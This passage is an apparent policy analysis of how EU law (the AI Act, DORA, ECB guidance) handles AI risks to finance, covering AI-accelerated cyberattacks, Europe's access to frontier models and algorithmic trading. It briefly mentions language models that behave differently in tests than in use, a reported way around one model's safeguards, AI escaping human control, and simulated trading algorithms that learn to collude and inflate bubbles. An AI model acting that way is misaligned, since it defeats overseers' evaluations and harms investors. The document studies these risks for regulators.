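The AI Act and financial law use the same phrase for different things. The 2010 regulation that created the ESRB defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system that could seriously harm the wider economy. The definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act doesn't mention the financial system. It has three parts:

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced ones.
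- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread on a large scale "across the value chain", from the model to the products and firms that depend on it.

The definition of systemic risk is broader than it first appears, because the AI Act's preamble includes disruptions of critical sectors and harm to economic security as examples. A financial crisis could therefore qualify, depending on how AI causes it.

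The clearest case is a cyberattack in which criminals use a frontier model to find security flaws and shut down payments in several countries. The danger would come from the model's advanced capabilities. The attack would harm society as a whole and could spread through every service with the same flaws. The preamble also lists offensive cyber capabilities as something providers should consider.

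A market crash fits the Act's definition of systemic risk less clearly. If many funds built trading agents on one leading model, the agents could all sell the same bonds on the same morning. The effect on the EU market could be severe, and the shared model would have spread it. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and this risk comes from many funds using the same model. A weaker model would have caused the same sell-off if as many funds had used it. A lawyer could still argue that the funds chose the model because it was among the best, but that argument is weaker.

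The AI Act doesn't cover the debts of AI companies. If a developer borrows more than it can repay, its lenders lose money however well its model writes code or finds security flaws.

The Code of Practice follows a similar pattern. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025, and a provider can use it to show that it meets its duties. Its chapter on safety names four risks that every signatory must assess:

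- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- help with large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people.

A market crash isn't one of the four risks, though providers also have to look for others. For cyberattacks, a provider must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, test the model against that level, and add safeguards or hold the model back if the risk is too high. Banks benefit from these rules in the same way as hospitals and power stations. The rules are the main way the Act protects the financial system as a whole, and they impose no duty on banks.

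The protection has gaps. Companies don't have to sign the Code, and Cecchetti and colleagues noted that some were unwilling to. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties in Article 55 but must show by other means that it meets them. The duties apply only to models placed on the EU market, and an attacker elsewhere can use a model that its maker has never offered in Europe.

### What the Commission can enforce since August 2026

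Providers of general-purpose models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

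Only the Commission has these powers over models, as the preamble to the European Union's July amendment confirms. A financial supervisor who thinks a model is dangerous to banks can't use the Act to give the model's maker an order.

The amendment also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for most of those that banks and insurers provide. So if an AI company builds a loan-assessment agent on its own model and sells it to a bank, the AI Office would supervise the company as provider, and the national financial supervisor would supervise the bank as deployer. If the agent wrongly refused a loan, either the company or the bank might be at fault, and the two authorities would have to work together to determine which.

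### Assessing a loan decision made by an AI agent

Adrian raised a difficult version of this problem at Sintra. "How do supervisors assess those kind of agentic loan decisions?" he asked, according to Reuters. He meant decisions in which an AI agent does much of a loan officer's work. It might read an applicant's bank statements, ask about a gap in income, compare the answers with the bank's policy and refuse the loan.

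A logistic regression treats the same facts the same way every time. But Cecchetti and colleagues point out that systems built on language models can give different answers to the same question at different times. A supervisor who reruns an application through an agent may therefore not get the original decision. The agent can also write a fluent explanation for a refusal, but that explanation may not describe what produced the refusal.

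The AI Act applies to agents. The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of AI systems and models sufficient to cover them. An agent that judges whether individuals are creditworthy will therefore be classed as high-risk from December 2027, and the bank using it will have to keep logs of the agent's actions and make human oversight possible.

Under Article 74, the supervisor will also be able to get full access to the documentation and to the data the provider used to train and test the system. It can ask for the source code if it needs it to judge compliance and has already tried other tests and audits without success. It can therefore learn a lot about a system that nobody can fully explain. For example, it could submit hundreds of pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age, and count how often the decisions differ.

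Several laws also give credit applicants a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear account of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. But this right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then.

Older EU law already gives people substantial rights over automated credit decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled, under EU data protection law, to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complicated formula would not be enough. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, will also let consumers ask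 for an explanation of an automated credit assessment and for a person to review it. The data protection right is already in force, while the AI Act's high-risk duties are delayed. These rights help applicants challenge a mistake after the event, whereas the Act's duties on data and testing are meant to prevent it.

The ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, contains the most detailed expectations for a bank's own models. A bank that uses machine learning to calculate its capital needs should be able to explain the model adequately and show that better performance justifies the extra complexity. According to a footnote in its March opinion, the ECB exempts simple regressions from the stricter expectations. The guide only explains how the ECB interprets existing law, but a bank needs the ECB's permission to use an internal model, so it has a strong reason to comply.

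The guide covers only models used to calculate capital. Many smaller banks don't have any, because they work out their capital needs from standard percentages set by law. The guide doesn't apply to lenders that aren't banks. The rights to an explanation protect only individuals, so a small company that an agent refuses can't use them, even though the refusal may put it out of business. The EBA's guidelines on lending also cover loans to companies, and under them banks should keep automated credit models traceable and open to audit. But the guidelines date from 2020, before banks had agents of this kind.

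Even a perfect explanation of each refusal would not settle Adrian's worry about how these systems will behave in a downturn. A supervisor who knows why an agent turned down one applicant in a good year still does not know whom it will turn down when unemployment doubles. Cecchetti and colleagues warned that AI systems predict rare events poorly because they learn from past data. A supervisor could ask a bank to run its agent on thousands of invented applications from a simulated recession. If several banks tested the same applications, the supervisor could also see whether their agents would all stop lending to the same people at once.

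If the answers remain unclear, a banking supervisor can also make a bank hold extra capital when it considers the bank's use or oversight of AI imprudent, as Cecchetti and colleagues suggest. The supervisor can do this without understanding every decision, as long as it shows that the bank doesn't understand its system well enough. This is the most practical answer to Adrian's question so far, and it comes from banking law. It would not work for non-bank lenders that have no capital requirements.

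### Whether the Act should cover financial stability

Many people in EU institutions think the AI Act is the wrong place to address financial stability. The European Parliament judged financial law "mainly sufficient" for firms' current use of AI, and warned that more legislation would add complexity and might deprive the sector of AI's benefits. Cecchetti and colleagues also expected existing financial tools to be enough, though with many of them recalibrated.

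Good practical reasons support this view. The danger from a trading system depends on how much money it controls, how much of that money is borrowed and what other firms are doing at the same time. Financial authorities, not the AI Office, collect this information. It also changes from day to day, whereas the Act's main checks take place before a system comes into use. A trading system that is harmless when one fund adopts it in January may be dangerous by June, when 50 funds have it, even if its code is the same.

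The opposing argument is that the authorities responsible for the stability of the EU's financial system have no general power to regulate AI companies, which are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU. DORA allows some oversight of critical technology suppliers, but it was designed to keep their services running, not to deal with a model that works properly and gives many funds the same advice. Cecchetti and colleagues suggested that AI providers might have to bear some of the losses their systems cause. Financial supervisors could not impose that on their own, and it would first require clear rules on who is legally responsible when an AI system does harm.

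Cecchetti and colleagues based their confidence in existing tools on developments up to the autumn of 2025, and allowed that later advances might require "an entirely new regulatory approach". The Parliament's judgement that autumn was also about AI "in its current form". Both assessments came before the security-focused models of spring 2026 that surprised the British authorities.

On balance, the case for using financial law is stronger for banks and funds than for the companies that make AI models. Registering a bond-trading system in an EU database would not make it safer, and an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights would have little to cover, so leaving trading out of Annex III is not in itself a failure of EU rules. But if many firms relied on one model in a way that endangered markets, financial supervisors could restrict the firms, while only the Commission could use the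 AI Act to make the provider change the model. The Commission would have to argue that the danger came from the model's advanced capabilities and not just from its popularity.

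## Cyberattacks faster than repairs, and Europe's access to the strongest models

The AI Act addresses cyberattacks by placing duties on the companies that build the most powerful models. DORA covers banks' own defences, but lawmakers wrote it when attackers usually needed days or weeks to turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack. In June 2026 the ESRB concluded that AI could do this in minutes or hours. Banks can't repair their systems that quickly without risking breakdowns, and most of the AI models that could help them catch up belong to American companies. Also in June, a US government order led one of those companies to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

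### How one flaw can become a financial problem

All large software contains mistakes, and some let an outsider read data or take control. Until recently, serious flaws were rarely found, and finding one took skilled people a long time. The finder usually gave the software's maker 90 days to prepare a repair, known as a patch, before announcing the flaw. Attackers then needed more time to exploit it. Banks came to rely on these delays, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note that accompanied its warning.

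AI finds more flaws, including some that people had missed for years in widely used systems. It can also produce a working attack in "minutes or hours", where experts needed "days or weeks", according to the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026). A patch can increase the danger for a bank that is slow to install it, because it gives attackers a clue to the flaw it fixes.

Banks repair the most dangerous software flaws first and leave the others for later. Before they install a patch in a critical system, they test it to make sure it doesn't break anything. This works as long as serious flaws are rare. Suppose a bank can assess and test 20 urgent patches a week, and software makers, using AI, start to release 60 a week. After four weeks, 160 patches are waiting, and the bank has to decide whether to install some of them untested.

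If a bank delays repairing a flaw, an attacker may use it to interrupt the bank's services, but a hasty repair can also bring a system down. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. Automatic defences involve a similar trade-off, since a system that disconnects itself at the first sign of an intruder also shuts out the bank's customers.

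The problem becomes systemic because banks rely on the same security products, cloud companies and open-source software (code that anyone may use and that volunteers often maintain). One flaw in a common component can therefore expose many banks on the same day. The ESRB was especially concerned about payment systems and the systems that complete securities trades, because banks can't easily switch to alternatives if these fail.

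Financial problems can also spread while most computers still work. In one of the ESRB's three hypothetical scenarios, criminals use AI to rob smaller banks, investment funds and cryptocurrency firms. Authorities have to wind up or rescue only one bank, but frightened customers of other small banks move their deposits to larger ones. Credit rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, and investors charge them more to borrow. In the other two scenarios, foreign intelligence services spy on large banks for a long time, and a hostile state disables payment systems while spreading false information. The ESRB did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios was.

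In June the ESRB's General Board rated systemic cyber risk "severe", which is a judgement rather than a measured probability. The board expected AI to strengthen defences eventually, as banks learn to use it to find and repair their own flaws. But it was worried about the next few years, when attackers can adopt the new tools at once while banks still have to replace old systems and follow procedures.

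### What the British tests measured

The ESRB took its main figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one of AISI's tests, called "The Last Ones", a model must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed about 11 steps on average, or 34% of the test.

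A few months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole test in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The ESRB wrote, correctly, that the latest models "are able to complete all steps", but they did not do so reliably.

These networks were small, and AISI notes that they had no active defenders or defensive tools and that a model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. The models also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. A large bank has staff who watch for intruders day and night. The test is therefore good evidence that the models improved quickly, but much weaker evidence that they could take over a bank.

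Other features of the tests understate what AI can do. AISI limited how much text each model could process in an attempt, and it expected the newest models to do even better with a larger allowance. Mythos Preview also did better than an earlier version that AISI had tested. A model can therefore become more dangerous between official tests, even if its maker doesn't release a new product.

AISI also tracks AI progress on shorter cybersecurity tasks, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than that trend predicted. AISI did not know whether the two models were the start of a faster trend or an exception.

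### What DORA requires

DORA applies to banks, insurers, investment firms, stock exchanges, cryptocurrency companies and most other financial firms in the EU. It makes a firm's management responsible for technology risk, even when an outside supplier runs the technology. Firms must know which systems their important services depend on, protect those systems, and prepare and test plans for restoring them. DORA and its technical standards also set intervals and deadlines.

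| Duty | How often or how soon | Difficulty when attacks speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the systems behind critical services for flaws | At least weekly | Attackers may use a new flaw within hours |
| Test those systems | At least yearly | Software and attack tools change many times in a year |
| Undergo a simulated attack on live systems (only firms that authorities select) | Normally at least every three years | AI may be far more capable by the next test |
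| Report a major incident | First notice within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of noticing it | The same attack may already have reached other firms |
| Keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers | Continuously | The register may miss suppliers further down the chain |

Banks may test more often than the rules require, and authorities can shorten the three-year interval for a particular firm, so they could fix part of this problem without a new law. But they couldn't demand a simulated attack every month, because the attack alone lasts at least 12 weeks and the bank then has to repair what the testers found. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held for three years, the length of task that AI can manage would double seven or eight times between two tests. AISI warns against treating this trend as a forecast.

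DORA's reporting rules suit faster attacks better, since they already set deadlines in hours. Authorities that hear quickly about an attack on one bank can warn others. Governments and financial authorities also have a framework, set up after a 2021 ESRB recommendation, for coordinating their response to a large cross-border attack. They can use it to share information, but not to repair a bank's software.

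### When safety procedures slow down repairs

DORA requires firms to record, test and approve changes to their systems. In a footnote to its July note, the ESRB pointed out that such rules keep systems stable but can also slow down defence against cyberattacks. This is its most specific criticism of existing regulation, though it didn't propose dropping the rules.

DORA's technical standards already let a firm install an urgent patch in an emergency and complete the assessment and approval afterwards, provided that it has adequate safeguards. But the exception is meant for unusual events, and a bank that used it every day would have little change control left.

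Supervisors could help by telling banks in advance which tests they may shorten, and for which systems. A mistake in a public website is easier to reverse than one in the ledger that records customers' balances. Without such guidance, a cautious manager may stick to the usual tests. If an attack then succeeds, the manager can at least show that the bank followed its rules, whereas an outage after an untested repair looks like the bank's own fault.

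### Whether AI developers count as critical suppliers

The ESAs oversee the technology suppliers whose failure would do the most damage to EU finance. They choose suppliers based on how many important firms rely on each one, whether those firms use it for critical work and how easily they could replace it. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

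DORA doesn't exclude AI developers. If enough banks relied on one company's model for critical work, the ESAs could add that company to the list. They could then inspect it and impose penalty payments if it withheld information. They could only recommend changes to its services, but national supervisors could, as a last resort, make banks stop using them.

However, many banks use AI models through a cloud company, so the model's developer is their supplier's supplier and might not appear in their registers of contracts. The ESRB saw the same weakness with open-source components, and noted that some financial firms don't have to keep a register at all.

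Even a complete register would leave out much of the danger, because the ESAs' criteria measure how far banks depend on a company, and criminals can attack a bank with a model that no bank uses. DORA gives the ESAs no power over that model's developer, because it doesn't supply the financial sector. Only the Commission, using the AI Act, could require the developer to reduce the risk.

The makers of ordinary software are a third group that DORA doesn't regulate directly, though many of the flaws are in their products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will fully apply from December 2027, will require manufacturers to design hardware and software securely and to deal with flaws throughout a product's life. Until then, a bank that needs a patch depends mainly on its contract with the manufacturer and the manufacturer's own interest in providing one.

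### "No fully effective" framework, or a solid foundation

The ESRB warned that if these risks struck many firms at once, systemic cyber risk could rise permanently, and that "no fully effective mitigation framework" was available. On the same day, 7 July, the ESAs (2026) called DORA and the AI Act "a solid foundation" for managing cyber and AI risks.

These statements differ more in emphasis than in substance. The ESRB described simultaneous failures, which individual banks can't prevent however well they comply. The ESAs described the rules that firms already have to follow, and said in the same sentence that the speed of the new tools raised concerns. Each bank can have sound legal duties while nobody has the power to make AI developers, software makers, volunteers and banks repair a shared flaw in the right order.

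The ESAs have a reason to speak well of DORA, since they wrote its technical standards and oversee the critical suppliers it covers. But in a letter to the largest banks, also dated 7 July, the ECB too considered DORA's requirements still valid. It said that AI had not introduced "entirely new risks" but had greatly increased the speed and scale of existing ones. None of the three bodies asked for DORA to be rewritten.

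The evidence supports them on DORA's basic duties. A bank that keeps its inventory up to date, limits what each employee can access and rehearses its recovery is safer whether or not the attacker uses AI. DORA's fixed intervals and its coverage of suppliers are weaker. The ESRB did not describe what a fully effective framework would look like, and perhaps no country could have one. Its warning is better evidence that coordination is missing than that the EU has neglected a known solution.

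### The ECB's letter and the test of 109 banks

Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, signed the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). She gave the banks until 31 October to submit action plans with concrete measures, budgets, deadlines and people in charge. She wanted them to start with systems accessible from the internet. They also had to prepare for more frequent patches, improve their monitoring, and check whether their suppliers could keep up. Over the longer term, they were to replace old technology and strengthen their ability to recover.

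The ECB also postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. Security specialists are scarce, and the postponement gives those at the banks more time for repairs.

Linklaters (2026) describes the ECB as using DORA to focus attention on cyber resilience. Using DORA let the ECB act within weeks of Lagarde's promise in Venice, but the letter went only to large banks. Other authorities supervise the small banks, funds and cryptocurrency firms that criminals attack in the ESRB's first scenario. Security also costs these firms more relative to their size, because a licence for a defensive tool or a team of specialists costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one.

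The Next Web's report on Lagarde's Venice speech was misleading about how well prepared the banks were. The "AI-powered" test it described was almost certainly the ECB's 2024 cyber resilience stress test of 109 banks. In its scenario, all preventive measures failed and an attack badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB wanted to see how banks would respond and recover. It did not test whether they could fix flaws as fast as an AI system could find them, and the models that alarmed supervisors in 2026 did not yet exist.

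The 2024 test is still relevant because a bank restores a damaged database in much the same way no matter who damaged it. All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents, and 28 of them also had to carry out a recovery test. The banks had not fixed every weakness, since Buch told them in her letter to address open findings from that test and from inspections "without delay".

After the October deadline, supervisors were to discuss each bank's plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB also promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, but the letter doesn't mention publishing them. For outsiders, the most useful figure would be how long banks take to install an urgent patch before and after they carry out their plans, because a plan can have a budget and a responsible manager and still leave repairs too slow.

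The ECB returned to the subject in public on 16 November, when it published a study by Wendelborn (2026), *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. Its financial stability review that month found that more capable AI was widening cyber risks, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). The European Banking Authority recommended stronger defences and better recovery planning. Lagarde named AI-assisted cyberattacks as her biggest immediate concern for global finance. In Bangkok a month earlier, she had said that banks should be encouraged to spend on cybersecurity, according to *Banche*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor.

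### Backup between institutions

If banks can't repair every flaw in time, some attacks will succeed, and the damage will depend on how quickly customers can use their money again. In Sintra, Breeden raised the idea of institutions backing each other up. Most banks already keep copies of their own data, but a copy is of little use if the attacker has also disabled the systems that read it.

An American scheme called Sheltered Harbor shows how banks can prepare for this. Participating banks store protected copies of customers' account data every night, in a common format and apart from their normal systems. If a bank goes down for a long time, another institution can load the data and give customers access to basic services, such as payments, while the first bank rebuilds its computers.

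This would be harder to arrange across the EU. The bank that steps in needs spare capacity, a legal right to use the data and an agreement on who pays if a balance turns out to be wrong. It may also use the same cloud company or security software as the bank it replaces, so both could fail on the same day. Supervisors would have to match banks that rely on different technology, but DORA's registers provide only part of the supplier information they need to do so. Backup would be most useful against the outages and loss of confidence that worried the ESRB, but it would not help with stolen data.

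### How Europe lost access to two models

Buch suggested in her letter that banks could use AI to find their own flaws before attackers do, as long as people oversee the tools. But the strongest models come from a few companies, and the ESRB named only one prominent developer based in the EU, the French company Mistral.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back their most capable cybersecurity models from general release. Selected companies and governments could use the models to find and repair flaws in important software through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. At first, most participants were American. According to the ESRB, Anthropic and OpenAI later admitted some EU institutions, but not from every member state.

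European banks can't join the programme, but when an American company fixes a flaw in a product they also use, they can install the patch. The programme doesn't help with software they wrote themselves, which at an old bank can include the system that keeps customers' accounts.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The Commerce Department's order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees, according to Fortune (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

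Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process. Anthropic is an interested party, and outsiders cannot check its account without the order or the government's evidence.

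Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 also returned, according to the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Lagarde's remark to *Les Échos* that Europe was "on the back foot" appeared in print a day after Fable 5 came back. The ESRB's note of 7 July was out of date too, since it still described Anthropic's latest models as restricted to US nationals.

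Europe's underlying problem remained after the models returned. The dispute was between an American company and its own government, and apparently concerned one model's safeguards, yet European customers lost the tools within hours. A bank that had built its defences around Fable 5 would have needed a replacement that evening. DORA already requires banks to plan for the loss of a supplier that supports a critical service, and this episode shows why. A weaker model might be enough for routine checks, but not against attackers who had the stronger one.

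The ESRB called for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new frontier models. It warned that limiting access to some countries or kinds of firm would divide the EU's financial market. No EU authority can force an American developer to provide a model that US law forbids it to export, so access to such a model would require an agreement with the US government. Wider access would also increase the risk of misuse, since each additional organisation with access is another place from which someone could misuse a model. The ESRB expects criminals to obtain comparable models eventually through theft, leaks or other means.

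Europe could also build its own models, and the ESRB's General Board called for more European capacity and expertise. A European model would protect banks only if it were nearly as good as the attackers' models. Building one would take years and a lot of money, so banks need other protection in the meantime.

### What an AI non-proliferation treaty could verify

The two models were still switched off when Lagarde called in Venice for AI governance modelled on non-proliferation treaties. She said Europe depended heavily on a handful of companies in a single country, and that this dependence was growing every day, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU*. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva had warned the week before that AI of Mythos's class "can be used to destroy the financial system".

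The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons dates from 1968. Five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. International inspectors check that countries don't divert uranium or plutonium to weapons. They can do this because the material is scarce, hard to make and measurable.

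AI models are much harder to track than plutonium. Inspectors may notice that plutonium is missing, but a trained model is a set of computer files, so a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and no treaty could recover those copies. AISI found that in 2025 downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in its cybersecurity tests, and that the gap had narrowed by February 2026. It did not know whether they would catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

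A ban on dangerous models would also need a definition of "dangerous". The ESRB noted that developers had trained the new models mainly to write good code, and that this also made them good at finding flaws. A country could hardly give up one skill without losing the other. A bank checking its own program and a criminal attacking it can both ask a model to find the program's mistakes, so inspectors couldn't tell defence from attack by looking at the model alone.

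They could check some other things:

- **Large training projects.** These need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors could count and measure. They would learn how much computing a company had used, but not exactly what its model could do.
- **Tests before release.** An international body could run tests like AISI's if developers gave it access. It would have to repeat them, because a later version of the same model may be more capable.
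- **Protection against theft.** Inspectors could examine how a company guards its models, as auditors already do for other sensitive data, though they couldn't prove that nobody had made a copy.
- **Access for defenders.** Governments could easily find out whether the promised banks and authorities had received a model, and when.

Access to the strongest models comes closest to what European officials asked for in June. It also resembles the central exchange in the nuclear treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons received useful technology. In an AI agreement, the United States might promise its partners early access for defence, and they might promise to guard the models and report misuse. Such a treaty wouldn't stop proliferation, but it could give banks several months to repair their systems before criminals had similar tools.

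China would be the hardest country to include and one of the most important, since several leading developers are Chinese. Under a treaty without it, American companies would be restrained but attackers could still use other models. The United States and China would each have to let outsiders examine technology that both consider important to national security. Washington and Moscow agreed to inspections of their nuclear missiles during and after the Cold War, but Beijing did not.

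On 5 November Lagarde said she hoped both countries would join an international framework, and that it would come as soon as possible and "in any case" before an incident, according to Radiocor's *Bce*. By then her concerns went beyond banks. She wanted protection for personal data and against AI that escapes human control and has no off switch, and gave the example of a tampered-with air traffic control system. Each of these aims would need different inspections. Early access for banks would not protect air traffic control, and confirming that a model had an off switch would not show who else held a copy.

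## AI agents that trade and pay

AI could also disturb markets without an attack. If many funds use similar trading agents, the agents may all sell at once and turn a small fall in prices into a large one. In simulations, trading algorithms have learned to push prices up and down together for profit, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. EU law requires trading firms and exchanges to be able to stop a faulty algorithm, but each firm's controls cover only its own orders.

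### How similar agents can deepen a fall

A market can work well even when many traders are badly informed, as long as their mistakes differ. Some overvalue a share and others undervalue it, so they trade with each other and the price stays roughly right. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research, points out that AI agents may make the same mistakes if they learned from similar data or run on the same model.

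Suppose 50 funds each use an agent with a 10% chance of misreading a certain kind of headline as a disaster. If the agents err independently, about five of them sell and the other 45 can buy. If they all run on one model and err together, there is a 90% chance that none of them sell and a 10% chance that all 50 do. The average number of sellers is five in both cases, so a supervisor who checked only each fund's error rate would see no difference.

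When all 50 sell, buyers can't absorb the orders at the current price, so the price drops. Agents that treat a falling price as bad news then sell more. Funds that bought with borrowed money must repay some of it or put up more collateral, and may sell other assets to do so. The fall then affects investors who never saw the headline. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that shared data and greater speed can make crises quicker and more severe.

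However, agents on the same model don't always make the same decision. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tests AI systems as investors deciding whether to pull their money out of a fund early. Leaving becomes more attractive as others leave, because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to pay them. When the right choice depended mainly on what the others would do, language models with identical instructions made different predictions about the others, so some left and some stayed. They behaved more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, which is closer to a real investor's position.

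Simpler algorithms that learn by trial and error coordinated much better but got worse results. When the fund's investment could default, they left the fund too often, even when the investment was sound, because a few bad losses had too much influence on what they learned. At least in this experiment, the results therefore support the fear of herding more for this older kind of AI than for language models.

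### How algorithms learn to hold back together

At Sintra, Itay Goldstein, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, presented two studies of learned coordination. The first, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025), is about traders who have information the rest of the market lacks.

Such traders have a reason to trade less. Suppose two of them know that a share priced at €100 is worth €112, and that every 1,000 shares they buy will raise the price by €2. For simplicity, both pay the final price.

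| First trader buys | Second trader buys | Final price | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 shares | 1,500 shares | €106 | €9,000 | €9,000 |
| 2,000 shares | 1,500 shares | €107 | €10,000 | €7,500 |
| 2,000 shares | 2,000 shares | €108 | €8,000 | €8,000 |

The two traders together earn most if both buy 1,500 shares. But either could make an extra €1,000 by buying 2,000 while the other sticks to 1,500, and if both try this, both end up worse off. Regulators have generally assumed that human traders can't resist this temptation for long without an explicit agreement. If the traders do resist it, other investors lose because the price stays further from what the share is worth.

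Dou and colleagues simulated a market with a few informed traders, a market maker who sets the price, "noise" traders who buy and sell at random, and investors who ignore news. They then replaced the informed traders with algorithms that use Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of the estimated profit from every action in every situation. After a trade, it blends the result into the old estimate. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, though less often as it learns. The algorithms had access only to the previous round's price and asset value.

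The algorithms still earned more than competing traders would. In markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored news, they learned to punish any algorithm that traded too much. In the example above, a price of €107 instead of €106 is a sign that one of them has bought too much. The others respond by trading aggressively for a while, which cuts everyone's profit to €8,000 a round. The algorithm that bought too much gained €1,000 once but loses €1,000 in each round of punishment, so after two rounds it is worse off than if it had not tried. This stops working when there is a lot of random trading, because that could also have caused the €107 price.

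In very noisy markets the algorithms traded cautiously anyway, because they learned badly, which the researchers call "artificial stupidity". Suppose an aggressive strategy either gains €40,000 or loses €20,000, depending on what the noise traders do, and averages €10,000, while a cautious strategy reliably earns €8,000. If an algorithm gives a new result the same weight as its old estimate, one loss cuts its estimate for the aggressive strategy from €10,000 to minus €5,000. It then switches to the cautious strategy and no longer gets the results that would correct the mistake. A gain would have raised the estimate to €25,000 and kept the algorithm on the aggressive strategy, but the next loss would have cut the estimate to €2,500, which is also below €8,000.

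*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that algorithms' profits were high when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. In both high-profit cases, prices contained less information and the market was less liquid, meaning it was harder to trade without moving the price.

### From holding back to making bubbles

The algorithms in the second study could also plan, by estimating how a trade would change their later opportunities. Their simulated market included trend-followers, investors who buy because a price has been rising. When good news arrived, the algorithms bought together and pushed the price above what the news justified. The trend-followers joined in, the algorithms sold to them, and the price fell back to the asset's true value. According to Reuters, Goldstein called this "potentially more disturbing" than the first result.

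*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons why such a scheme should fail. Once the bubble is large, each participant does best by selling before the others. If no large bubble forms, it is hard to punish whoever failed to help. The algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. They ended up creating bubbles when trend-following was strong, so the danger depends on the other investors as well as on the AI.

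### How far the results carry over to real markets

The experiments show that algorithms can coordinate without an agreement, but not how often this happens. Dou and colleagues describe the first study as a qualitative proof of concept. All its AI traders used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers think helps collusion but isn't essential to it. They add that real firms' AI traders may end up similar because the firms build on the same underlying models.

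They also argue that no firm would want to break the pattern with a better algorithm, because rivals would copy it until nobody made much money. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because trading firms have spent heavily for years on being slightly faster than each other, even though they knew rivals would catch up.

Goldstein thinks the results are credible for real markets because, unlike people in a laboratory, algorithms "do not know the difference" between an experiment and the real thing. That is true of an algorithm that only keeps a table of expected profits. But the simulated market still differs from a real one, because the same few traders meet in every round and no newcomer can buy the shares they leave alone. Goldstein's claim is also doubtful for language models. At the same forum, Breeden referred to evidence that some of them behave differently in tests than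 in use.

Data from real markets would be more persuasive, but Goldstein says researchers can't see which traders use which algorithms. Dou and colleagues report that Gary Gensler, when he chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input. His remark is a reason to investigate, but it isn't a measurement of what happens in those markets.

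Brown (2025), in the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". To collude is to have a secret agreement, he argues, and the researchers say there was none. Investors still get a worse price, but the distinction matters to a regulator, who may have to show an agreement before punishing anyone.

### How much trading firms leave to AI

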